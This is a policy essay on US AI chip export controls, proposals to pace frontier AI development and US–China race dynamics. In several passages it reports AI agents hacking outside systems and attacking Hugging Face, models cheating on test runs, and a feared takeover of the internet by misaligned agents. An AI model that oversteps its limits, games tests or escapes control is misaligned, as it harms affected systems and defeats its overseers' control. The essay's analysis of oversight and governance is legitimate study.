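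The White House said it reversed this decision partly because China had eased its limits on exporting rare-earth magnets, according to *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs*. About two weeks later, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask whether anyone could track H20s or turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such "backdoors", Fortune (2025) reported. At the end of August, the company still didn't know whether it could sell to China, a market that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued at $50 billion (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*).

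The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, the family that includes Nvidia's most powerful chips. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse any application to sell H200s to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States. By March, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's stock (*Nvidia reopens China chip pipeline amid shifting US policy* (2026)). These orders may not all be delivered, because the US and Chinese governments can each still block a sale.

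### Which rules stand now?

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that will give a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, although American-owned companies there are mostly exempt.

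A "significant volume" means more than 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. Cunningham estimates that the final training run of a model like Kimi K3 would take five days on 50,000 Nvidia chips, which implies at least 11 months on 760. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among linked data centres. A company that only wants to run a finished model can more easily rent small blocks of chips from unrelated owners, so the rule restricts training more than use.

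The same rule abolished the only American export control written specifically for model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had introduced the control, which would have covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), but BIS never enforced it. The United States now regulates chip exports much more closely than exports of the models trained on them.

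Congress may add to these rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days. The bill's three chip measures will not be law until Congress passes it and the president signs it.

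The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but allow case-by-case sales of H200s (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The administration already blocks Blackwell sales to China, but a president can reverse his own policy more easily than a law. The Chip Security Act would require chips to have a way of detecting smuggling, and the MATCH Act would make it harder for China to buy chip-making machines from foreign suppliers (Rocco, in *Senate NDAA takes major step to strengthen AI chip export controls*). In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three. Congress had dropped another chip measure from the previous year's defence bill.

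The Chip Security Act could also give Beijing a better argument for telling Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. Chinese regulators accused Nvidia in 2025 of selling chips that could be tracked, and the act would make some form of tracking compulsory.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is the most detailed recent argument for tighter controls. It describes two possible versions of the year 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its controls, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, the United States has left the loopholes open or loosened the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies then sell cheap models around the world, the Chinese state adopts AI quickly, and its hackers have tools almost as good as America's.

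Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have the talent, electricity and data to compete, but too little compute. It says they stay close to American developers by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, and that if Washington stops these practices, the American lead will grow. In Anthropic's view, a large lead would give democracies time to set rules for AI, make Beijing more willing to negotiate on safety and reduce the pressure on developers to release models without proper testing.

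Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Chinese companies offer cheaper alternatives to its models, and it says they copy those models without permission. It also asks Washington to help American AI companies win customers abroad. Its opponents have money at stake too. Nvidia's Huang, quoted in the title of Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025), wants to sell chips to China. Anthropic has at least given up some revenue by refusing Chinese-owned customers, but its forecasts need the same checking as Nvidia's.

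### Do the loopholes explain how China keeps up?

Chhabra calls advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant "controllable factor" in the contest. Washington can restrict China's access to these, but it can't restrict China's supply of engineers or electricity. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States.

Statements by Chinese executives support the claim that compute is their bottleneck. Liang Wenfeng and Justin Lin have both complained of a shortage, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company as saying that supplying the controlled American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact. A shortage can also force engineers to use chips more efficiently. Anthropic replies that discovering efficient methods itself takes compute, because developers must run experiments to see which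 ideas work. That is true for the developer that discovers a method, but other developers can learn the method by reading about it.

There is plenty of evidence of smuggling. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Megaspeed, a company under American scrutiny, reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its share of the cooling and networking needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips. On that estimate, filling the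 reported orders for H200s would legally send China at least twice as many chips as smugglers have.

Renting chips abroad was a loophole in American export controls. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, and Anthropic says that American law covered sales of chips but not remote access to them. BIS now makes claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". The November rule seems to have had an immediate effect. By 4 December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled, and it reported that Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

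Distillation's contribution is harder to measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all complain about it, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts. Some of the evidence comes from China. A former ByteDance researcher called distillation a shortcut that spares Chinese laboratories from building their own sources of training data, and an article in a state-owned outlet described it as a "back door" on which they depend. None of this evidence shows how many months distillation saves.

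We can roughly estimate how much Chinese developers gain from American work of every kind. If American research is 1.9 times as fast, as Parrack estimates, a Chinese company that learned nothing from the Americans would do about six months of American work each year, and so fall almost six months further behind. The measured gap hasn't grown that fast. Some of the difference must come from smuggled chips and distillation, but some comes from sources that no export rule can block. Chinese engineers read American papers and learn from every American release what is possible.

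### Is a lead of 12 to 24 months realistic?

Anthropic doesn't derive this range, but the same rough method can estimate what reaching it would take. Suppose the gap is about five months at the end of 2026, near the middle of the published estimates. If Chinese developers stopped benefiting from American work entirely, the gap would grow to about 16 months by the end of 2028. If they kept half the benefit, it would grow to about 11 months. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore possible with strict enforcement, but a two-year lead would require more than that.

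Anthropic thinks AI itself could add to the advantage of the country with more compute, and it cites a study estimating that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. As models do more of the research, the country with more compute can run more automated researchers, which improve the next model. Such self-improvement could widen the gap quickly, but it would also make a good model more valuable to steal. A Chinese developer that obtained the weights of an automated researcher could erase much of the lead in a day, if it had enough chips to run it.

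Even a lead of a few months can be useful. Anthropic reports that Mozilla, with early access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month than in all of 2025. Mozilla could fix them before attackers had a comparable model. That benefit came from restricting one model's release, and Firefox users everywhere shared in it, including those in China.

### Did the controls help Huawei?

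Supporters and opponents of the controls both point to Huawei. Opponents argue that a ban on American chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Huawei has expanded, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that it would make millions of chips in one year but run short of high-bandwidth memory the next. That forecast supports both positions, because one American control shields Huawei from competition while another limits its supply of memory.

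But Nvidia is growing faster. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output of computing power falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. Anthropic also points out that Beijing began to subsidise its chip industry years before the controls. Its "Made in China 2025" plan dates from 2015. But subsidies alone hadn't persuaded Chinese AI companies to give up Nvidia, and the controls probably did more to make them accept an inferior product.

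The controls have therefore slowed Chinese laboratories in the short run and may strengthen Chinese chipmakers in the long run. Which effect matters more depends on when AGI arrives. If it takes three years, Huawei will probably not have caught up. If it takes fifteen, the United States may have used up its leverage early and created a competitor that no longer needs American technology. So people who disagree only about when AGI will arrive can reasonably disagree about the controls.

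### Would a larger lead make anyone more careful?

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support to the last step of Anthropic's argument. But Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that controls that work badly could leave China desperate but still close enough to win by taking risks.

Even if the controls work well, somebody has to decide to use the extra time for safety. *2028* asks Washington to close loopholes, stop distillation and promote American exports, but not to require American developers to use any of their lead for testing. Amodei did call for a slower pace four months later. Without a commitment to use the lead for safety, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could use up an 18-month lead over China racing each other.

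### A costly illusion?

Paul Triolo, who analyses Chinese technology policy, argues against the whole strategy in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025 for The Cairo Review. He says the controls have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars that they could have spent on research, but he doesn't break down the figure. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the H20 was a real loss, because it had made those chips for China and couldn't easily sell them elsewhere. The loss on newer chips is smaller as long as American companies will buy every one Nvidia can make.

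Triolo's point about retaliation has held up better. China has restricted critical minerals and rare earths, and the H20 reversal suggests that this worked. After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures again (EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026)). China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that the trade truce between China and the United States expires on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it, and that China has only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chhabra replies that trading chips for minerals is a bad bargain, because China would keep its side only until it could make its own chips. He may be right, but a country that needs the minerals this year may have to make the trade anyway.

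Triolo also says that China's leading AI companies are civilian and have few or no military links, so the controls deny Chinese people better medicine and cleaner energy for little gain in security. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A civilian developer can't easily prevent military use once it has published a model's weights. But Triolo is right that the controls also deny civilians useful technology, because the chips that could train a model for the army are the same ones that could train a model for a hospital.

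Triolo's prediction that the controls would prevent any international agreement on AI safety looks too pessimistic. In September 2026, with the controls still in force, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). They met again in Shenzhen in November, days after BIS announced its new rule, and pledged more cooperation on AI. The US Treasury, whose secretary describes the dialogue with Beijing, helped write that rule, according to BIS (2026). But talking is easier than accepting limits, so Triolo could still be right about the agreements that matter most.

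### Containment and the race

Chinese officials and state media describe the controls as an attempt to hold China back. When the three chip bills were added to the American defence bill in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Li Yong, a trade researcher whom Qi interviewed for Global Times, said that American companies and politicians both see AI as the key to continued US hegemony. Zhou Mi, of another Chinese institute, said Americans assume that others "will do to them what they would do to others".

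American statements lend this view some support. Chhabra told senators that the main question was how to keep China behind in the most important technologies "for as long as possible". Washington also hasn't said what China would have to change for the controls to end, which it could do if they were a response to particular conduct, such as repression in Xinjiang or careless testing.

The controls are narrower than general containment. They exempt online shops' recommendation systems, leave most trade alone and allow some H200 sales. Even if they did count as containment, they could still be justified, because a government may have good reasons to keep a dangerous technology from a rival. China also seeks independence from foreign technology while using other countries' dependence on its minerals as leverage.

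The more serious worry is that denial starts the race it is meant to help America win. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that an American sprint could provoke a Chinese one, and the controls might do the same. If Washington treats AI as decisive and tries to cut China off from it, Chinese leaders may conclude that it is decisive. Triolo thinks this security dilemma could lead to war. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were about to reach AGI with chips from Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise wouldn't have. The controls remove one reason for restraint, since China has less to lose from the destruction of Taiwanese factories whose best chips it can't buy. Either government might also attack the other's data centres.

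Anthropic and others who favour controls can answer that a race takes both motive and means, and that controls reduce China's means even if they strengthen its motive. Supporters can add that Xi wanted to lead in AI anyway. At a Politburo session in April 2025, he told officials to "face up to the gap" with other countries in basic theory and key technologies. But he said this two and a half years after the controls began, so it doesn't show what he would have wanted without them.

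So far, Beijing has prioritised domestic chips over fast AI research. But if the race is a stag hunt, in which each side holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same, every new American control gives Chinese leaders another reason to doubt that Washington will hold back. Offering to relax specific controls in return for specific limits would damage trust less than imposing controls with no stated end.

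### Does the argument apply at home?

The case for denial doesn't depend on the speed claim, although China's speed at building power stations makes chips more important to withhold. It doesn't depend on the danger claim either if the aim is simply to stay ahead of a rival, and American policy often seems to have that aim. In the H20 reversal, the US treated chips as something to trade for magnets. In May 2025 Trump also agreed AI infrastructure deals in the Middle East, despite opposition in Congress to selling large numbers of chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both absolute monarchies. If the US restricted sales because a government was unaccountable, those sales would need the same scrutiny as sales to China.

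Anthropic's own case depends on the danger claim, mostly on the part about abuse. That part is fairly strong, because China's leaders have a record of mass repression and face few domestic checks. The part about accidents is harder to apply to only one country. If Chinese developers should get fewer chips because they test too little, so should an American developer whose models cheat in half of their test runs or whose agents break into other companies.

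Defenders of the controls can point out that the US government has other ways to restrain an American developer. Congress can require tests, courts can award damages and the police can enter the building. The government has none of these powers over a laboratory in Hangzhou, so withholding chips may be its only influence there. That is a good reason to treat the two countries differently, but it assumes that the United States uses its powers at home. Congress could require American and foreign companies alike to pass safety tests before they get access to very large amounts of compute, but it has not yet made even the tests mandatory.

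## Can one side slow down without losing?

Mandatory safety tests would take time, and many American officials think their country has no time to spare. In a Washington Post column in September 2026, Marc Thiessen quoted Chris Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who holds a strong version of this worry. A country that falls behind in most technologies can catch up later, but Brose fears that once AI improves itself, a country that loses its lead may never regain it.

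An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the first AI that can do research unaided takes six months to build a better successor. The successor takes three months to build the next model, and the time keeps halving. A rival with the same resources starts six months later. After 11 months the leader has finished three generations and nearly a fourth, while the rival is still building its first. The halving would have to stop eventually, because experiments take time and chip factories take years to build, but by then the rival might be too far behind to catch up.

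In the same example, the leader could wait five months before starting and still finish every generation ahead of its rival. So Brose's argument is only a reason not to slow down by more than the lead. But nobody knows exactly how long the lead is. Published estimates put the best Chinese models about two to eight months behind. A government that planned around an eight-month lead when it had only two months would lose.

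### What would a lead decide?

Falling behind for good matters most if the leading country can use its better AI to dominate everyone else. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence, in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in a 2025 collection from the policy research centres RAND and Perry World House. A government worried about its missiles can build more launchers, move them more often or surround them with decoys, none of which requires advanced AI.

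Fearon is also among the sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues who argue that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. This delay matters especially when one side's lead is short. A superintelligence might design a perfect missile shield in an afternoon, but factories would have to build thousands of interceptors before the rival caught up.

Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They add that even a mistaken fear of a disarming attack could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. A lead might therefore endanger both countries even if it were of little use.

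The blogger Scott Alexander questioned the idea of a race in "Most Technologies Aren't Races" (2023). No country came to rule the world by being first with electricity, cars or computers, because others soon had them too. He allows that AI could be different if it improves itself very quickly, but in that case whether anyone can control the AI matters more than which country builds it.

This complicates Brose's argument, because faster self-improvement makes it riskier both to slow down and to go at full speed. A country that loses a few months can probably make them up if self-improvement is slow. If it is fast enough to make a lost lead permanent, developers also have very little time to notice that a model has gone wrong before it builds the next one.

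### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that America's task was largely to avoid "squandering our advantage". By September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had concluded that the industry was moving too fast to be safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing, which means deliberately keeping frontier AI research below its maximum speed without halting it.

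Amodei had changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He told every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

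People were calling for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or hack anything, and researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals they intend.

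His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR the kind of continuous access that employees have, so that they can examine training as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
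- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

An American slowdown alone probably wouldn't provide the time Amodei wants. In November, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept going at full speed, an extra year or two would use up the whole lead and more. Either China has to slow down as well, or American companies have to find a way to slow down without losing a month of their lead for every month they gain.

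### A speed limit on self-improvement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The essay also outlines a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a company from releasing a model, or even using it internally, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This would prevent the rapid succession of models in the example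 above.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, expects such a rule to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide ranges, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

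If American companies had to wait and China didn't slow down at all, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up between about 30% and 80% of a lead of 6 to 12 months. America could probably do that once without losing its lead, but Lifland thinks safety requires many years, which is longer than the lead itself. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would have America resume "as slowly as possible without losing".

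Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies spend on AI research. A cap is easier to check because inspectors can count chips, whereas companies and officials will argue about whether a model has passed a threshold. But a cap restrains careful companies as much as careless ones, and better methods gradually let a company do more with the same chips.

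### Anthropic's six weeks

The November essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, and that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that had been making models more capable to alignment and similar work.

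Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But in the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay is shorter than the pause because research and development continue while the big run is on hold, so researchers can keep improving the methods they will use in it.

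This makes the delay poor evidence about whether a country can slow down without losing. Three days is less than 2% of even a six-month lead, so Anthropic has given up very little to China. It may have gained more than estimated, because engineers can do a lot to secure a data centre in six weeks. Anthropic also says it will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing so throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and of white-collar work by about four, so the 14-day wait would set Anthropic back more than the six-week delay.

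Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up by delaying. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now be working on the later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the announcement if it were a cover for racing ahead. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if they were free to publish their findings.

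### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord's title is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

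*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it too. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

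None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and all of them are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, but a company that ignores the accord breaks no new law. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open turning those standards into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment in itself.

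Independent auditors could still do some good. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, outsiders found gaps in the company's monitoring, and OpenAI then improved it. But an auditor who visits occasionally sees less than an evaluator who works inside the company, and whoever hears a warning must be willing to act on it. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

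### Should companies set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think Amodei should decide how fast to go. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and is preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters in a row. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit whichever company was ahead.

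Amodei's motives may be good, but companies have trouble judging their own caution. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used rough odds to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when a competitor does, then leaving the race makes things worse. The reasoning is sound given those numbers, but OpenAI could do the same calculation with the names reversed, and so could Beijing. Each would keep racing because it considered itself the safest, though at most one of them could be right.

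In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread because recruits and customers demand them from its competitors. The practices do sometimes spread, but a company that stays ahead to set an example also prompts its competitors to try to catch up. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

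Karpf's objection has less force against the law that Amodei proposed in November, under which elected legislators would set the rules and officials would enforce them. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. If one American company slows down alone, the others can overtake it even if nothing changes in China. A law would slow them all together, which leaves competition with China as the main argument against it.

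### Forethought's calculation

Avi Parrack, writing for Forethought, has tried to work out whether the United States could slow down without losing. Parrack starts from the view that America's most valuable lead is in chips rather than models, because a thief can copy a model's weights but not a data centre.

Parrack estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and does research about 1.9 times as fast. These figures fit a simple rule, that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which we can use to work out what an American company could give up. Suppose both companies now spend the same share of their compute on making models more capable, and set the Chinese company's research compute and speed to 1.

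| American research compute | American research speed | Share of its research compute freed for safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.9 | None |
| 2 | 1.4 | 43% |
| 1 | 1 | 71% |

An American company could therefore move 43% of its research compute to safety and security and still increase its lead, or move 71% and maintain it. Parrack describes both choices in general terms, and the percentages are calculated from the 3.5-fold advantage.

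The last row also suggests that America might gain time without using up its lead by slowing to the Chinese company's speed. If dangerous capabilities were one year away at full American speed, they would then be 1.9 years away, giving American researchers about 11 more months to study the risks. That is close to the lower end of what Amodei asked for. If the capabilities were two years away at full speed, the researchers would gain almost two years.

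These figures are optimistic in some ways. Companies also need chips to serve their customers, who pay for the research. Doubling the compute less than doubles the speed of safety research, as with other research. And Chinese companies have kept up better than the 1.9-fold difference implies, partly by copying American work.

However, a follower that depends on copying the leader's models has less to copy when the leader slows down, so some of China's progress would slow automatically, though nobody knows how much. If Chinese developers turned out to need little help from American models, a slower American pace meant to preserve the lead would shrink it.

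Parrack gives another reason to think America could slow down without losing. With nine times China's compute, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of its own models, even if Chinese models became just as good. That would be enough to assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker. If China put half its compute into research and a single American project matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. That would fall to 14 times if four American companies each matched the Chinese effort.

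Having more copies of a model helps with jobs like finding flaws in software or running factories. It helps less against an attack that only has to succeed once, such as the release of an engineered virus. And if one side's models became far more capable, the other side's larger number of copies might not matter.

Slowing down might also lose less time than it seems to, if it prevented failures like those that delayed OpenAI in 2026. Parrack adds, citing a 2024 RAND report, that American companies are not on course to protect their models against a determined foreign government. If China can steal the best model as soon as it exists, America gains little by building it sooner.

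### How the calculation could fail

Parrack considers three ways America could slow down and still lose. In the simplest, China pools its compute while American companies keep working separately. A Chinese project with four times the compute of today's leading Chinese company would have slightly more than a leading American company, and by the square-root rule its research would be about 7% faster. An American company that had just moved most of its research compute to safety would be much slower than the Chinese project.

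The United States could respond by pooling its own chips, but competing companies would have to share secrets, probably with the government's help. A single American project would also make it easier for a few people to seize power. A simpler option could be a law setting the American research cap at a multiple of the largest Chinese project, so that the cap rose if that project grew. Washington would then need to know that project's size. Intelligence agencies might detect a huge new data centre, but they could miss an order for existing ones to work together.

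Export controls could also fail while America was going slowly. If Chinese companies tripled their compute by smuggling chips, buying them legally or making their own, America's compute advantage would fall from 3.5-fold to about 1.2-fold, and its research would be only about 8% faster than China's. That would leave almost no margin to use for safety work. This explains why Amodei wants to keep the export controls while slowing down at home. It is also a reason not to go slowly for too long, because Huawei would have more time to improve its chips.

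America could still lose its lead by accident. A Chinese company might discover a better training method, or American officials might misjudge the gap. Whether America could recover depends on Brose's claim about self-improvement, which we can roughly test with Parrack's numbers. An American company that fell two months behind would still have its chips. If it returned to full speed, and its research was 1.9 times as fast as its rival's, it would catch up in a little over two months.

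But the 1.9-fold figure assumes that both sides have equally good AI researchers. If a Chinese company's two-month lead gave it models that almost doubled the speed of its research, that would cancel the American advantage in chips, and the gap would never close. Nobody has shown that two months can make that much difference today, but it could later, when AI does most of the research. Slowing down is therefore safer before AI research is fully automated than during the automation, though it would be more useful during it, when developers have the dangerous systems in front of them.

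### Does racing defeat itself?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. A government races because it believes superintelligence would let it defeat any rival, and Katzke and Futerman examine what else would be true if it did.

The dangers of a race to superintelligence grow with the power it would give the winner. If an American superintelligence could disarm China, Chinese leaders who understood this would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded, by sabotage or even war. An AI that could defeat a nuclear-armed state could also defeat the state that built it, if its developers lost control. And whoever commanded it could use it against Congress and the courts as easily as against China.

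The physicist Max Tegmark opposes a democratic coalition racing to AGI, mainly because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He thinks such a race would end with the AI in control rather than the coalition. He also thinks each government has a selfish reason to impose safety standards at home, since neither the Chinese Communist Party nor the American government wants to lose power to a machine. That reason applies even if the two governments don't trust each other.

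Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk": the United States could lose the race, cause a war or lose control of superintelligence. Politicians who want to race often overlook the risk of losing, although at most one country can win. The United States could even lose a race it had provoked.

A war could begin because AI gives commanders less time to decide, or because a weaker country lets it control nuclear launches, much as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly automated retaliation. It could also begin because both sides expect to win, since governments can count missiles but can't reliably measure AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a state would attack just to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Rendall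 and colleagues consider an attack more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was already improving itself rapidly.

Someone who still wants to race has to reject part of this reasoning. They could say that American nuclear weapons would deter China from attacking American data centres. But then Chinese nuclear weapons should also deter America from trying to dominate China, which makes winning the race less valuable. They could answer that superintelligence would eventually make Chinese weapons useless. That only works if Chinese leaders don't realise this until it is too late, which seems unlikely when the American president publicly announces that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

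Supporters of racing have to believe that developers can make superintelligence safe in the time the race leaves them. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a healthy lead could use some of that time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that its government would have to want to do so, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

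A supporter of racing could instead argue that a high risk of disaster is acceptable because a Chinese victory would be just as bad. That position is consistent, but few politicians would defend it openly. Anyone who holds it would also have to explain how American checks on power would survive, since an AI that can overpower China can also overpower those checks.

These arguments are much stronger against a sprint to superintelligence than against staying a few months ahead with models that people can still control. Even if they are right, a country may not be able to slow down alone, because a rival may race anyway. Rendall and colleagues suggest that sharing methods of controlling AI with the rival would help even then. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation,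 because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. An American developer that found a reliable way to control advanced AI would have the same reason to share it with China. Some alignment methods also make models more useful, so sharing them could help a rival catch up, but that risk is worth taking if the alternative is a Chinese AI that nobody controls.

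## Can rivals that distrust each other agree on limits?

Telling a rival how to keep its AI under control takes little trust, because the country that shares the method loses little if the rival ignores it. Agreeing to limit AI development takes much more, since a country that keeps to the limit could lose the race to one that secretly breaks it. The usual objection to such limits is that they would bind only the United States, because an unaccountable government can cheat more easily. If Washington broke an agreement, an engineer might tell a reporter, a congressional committee might ask where the money had gone, or a company might sue, whereas nobody in China could safely reveal that Beijing had broken it.

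### How likely does discovery have to be?

The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing can make this objection more precise. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. Write g for what a side gets by racing alone, which is 4 in their example. They don't include secret cheating, but suppose the other side discovers it early with probability p and starts racing too. Cheating is then worth 2p + (1 − p)g, and it doesn't pay as long as

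p ≥ (g − 3)/(g − 2).

If g is 4, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter both sides from cheating, but if g is 10, the chance has to be 87.5%.

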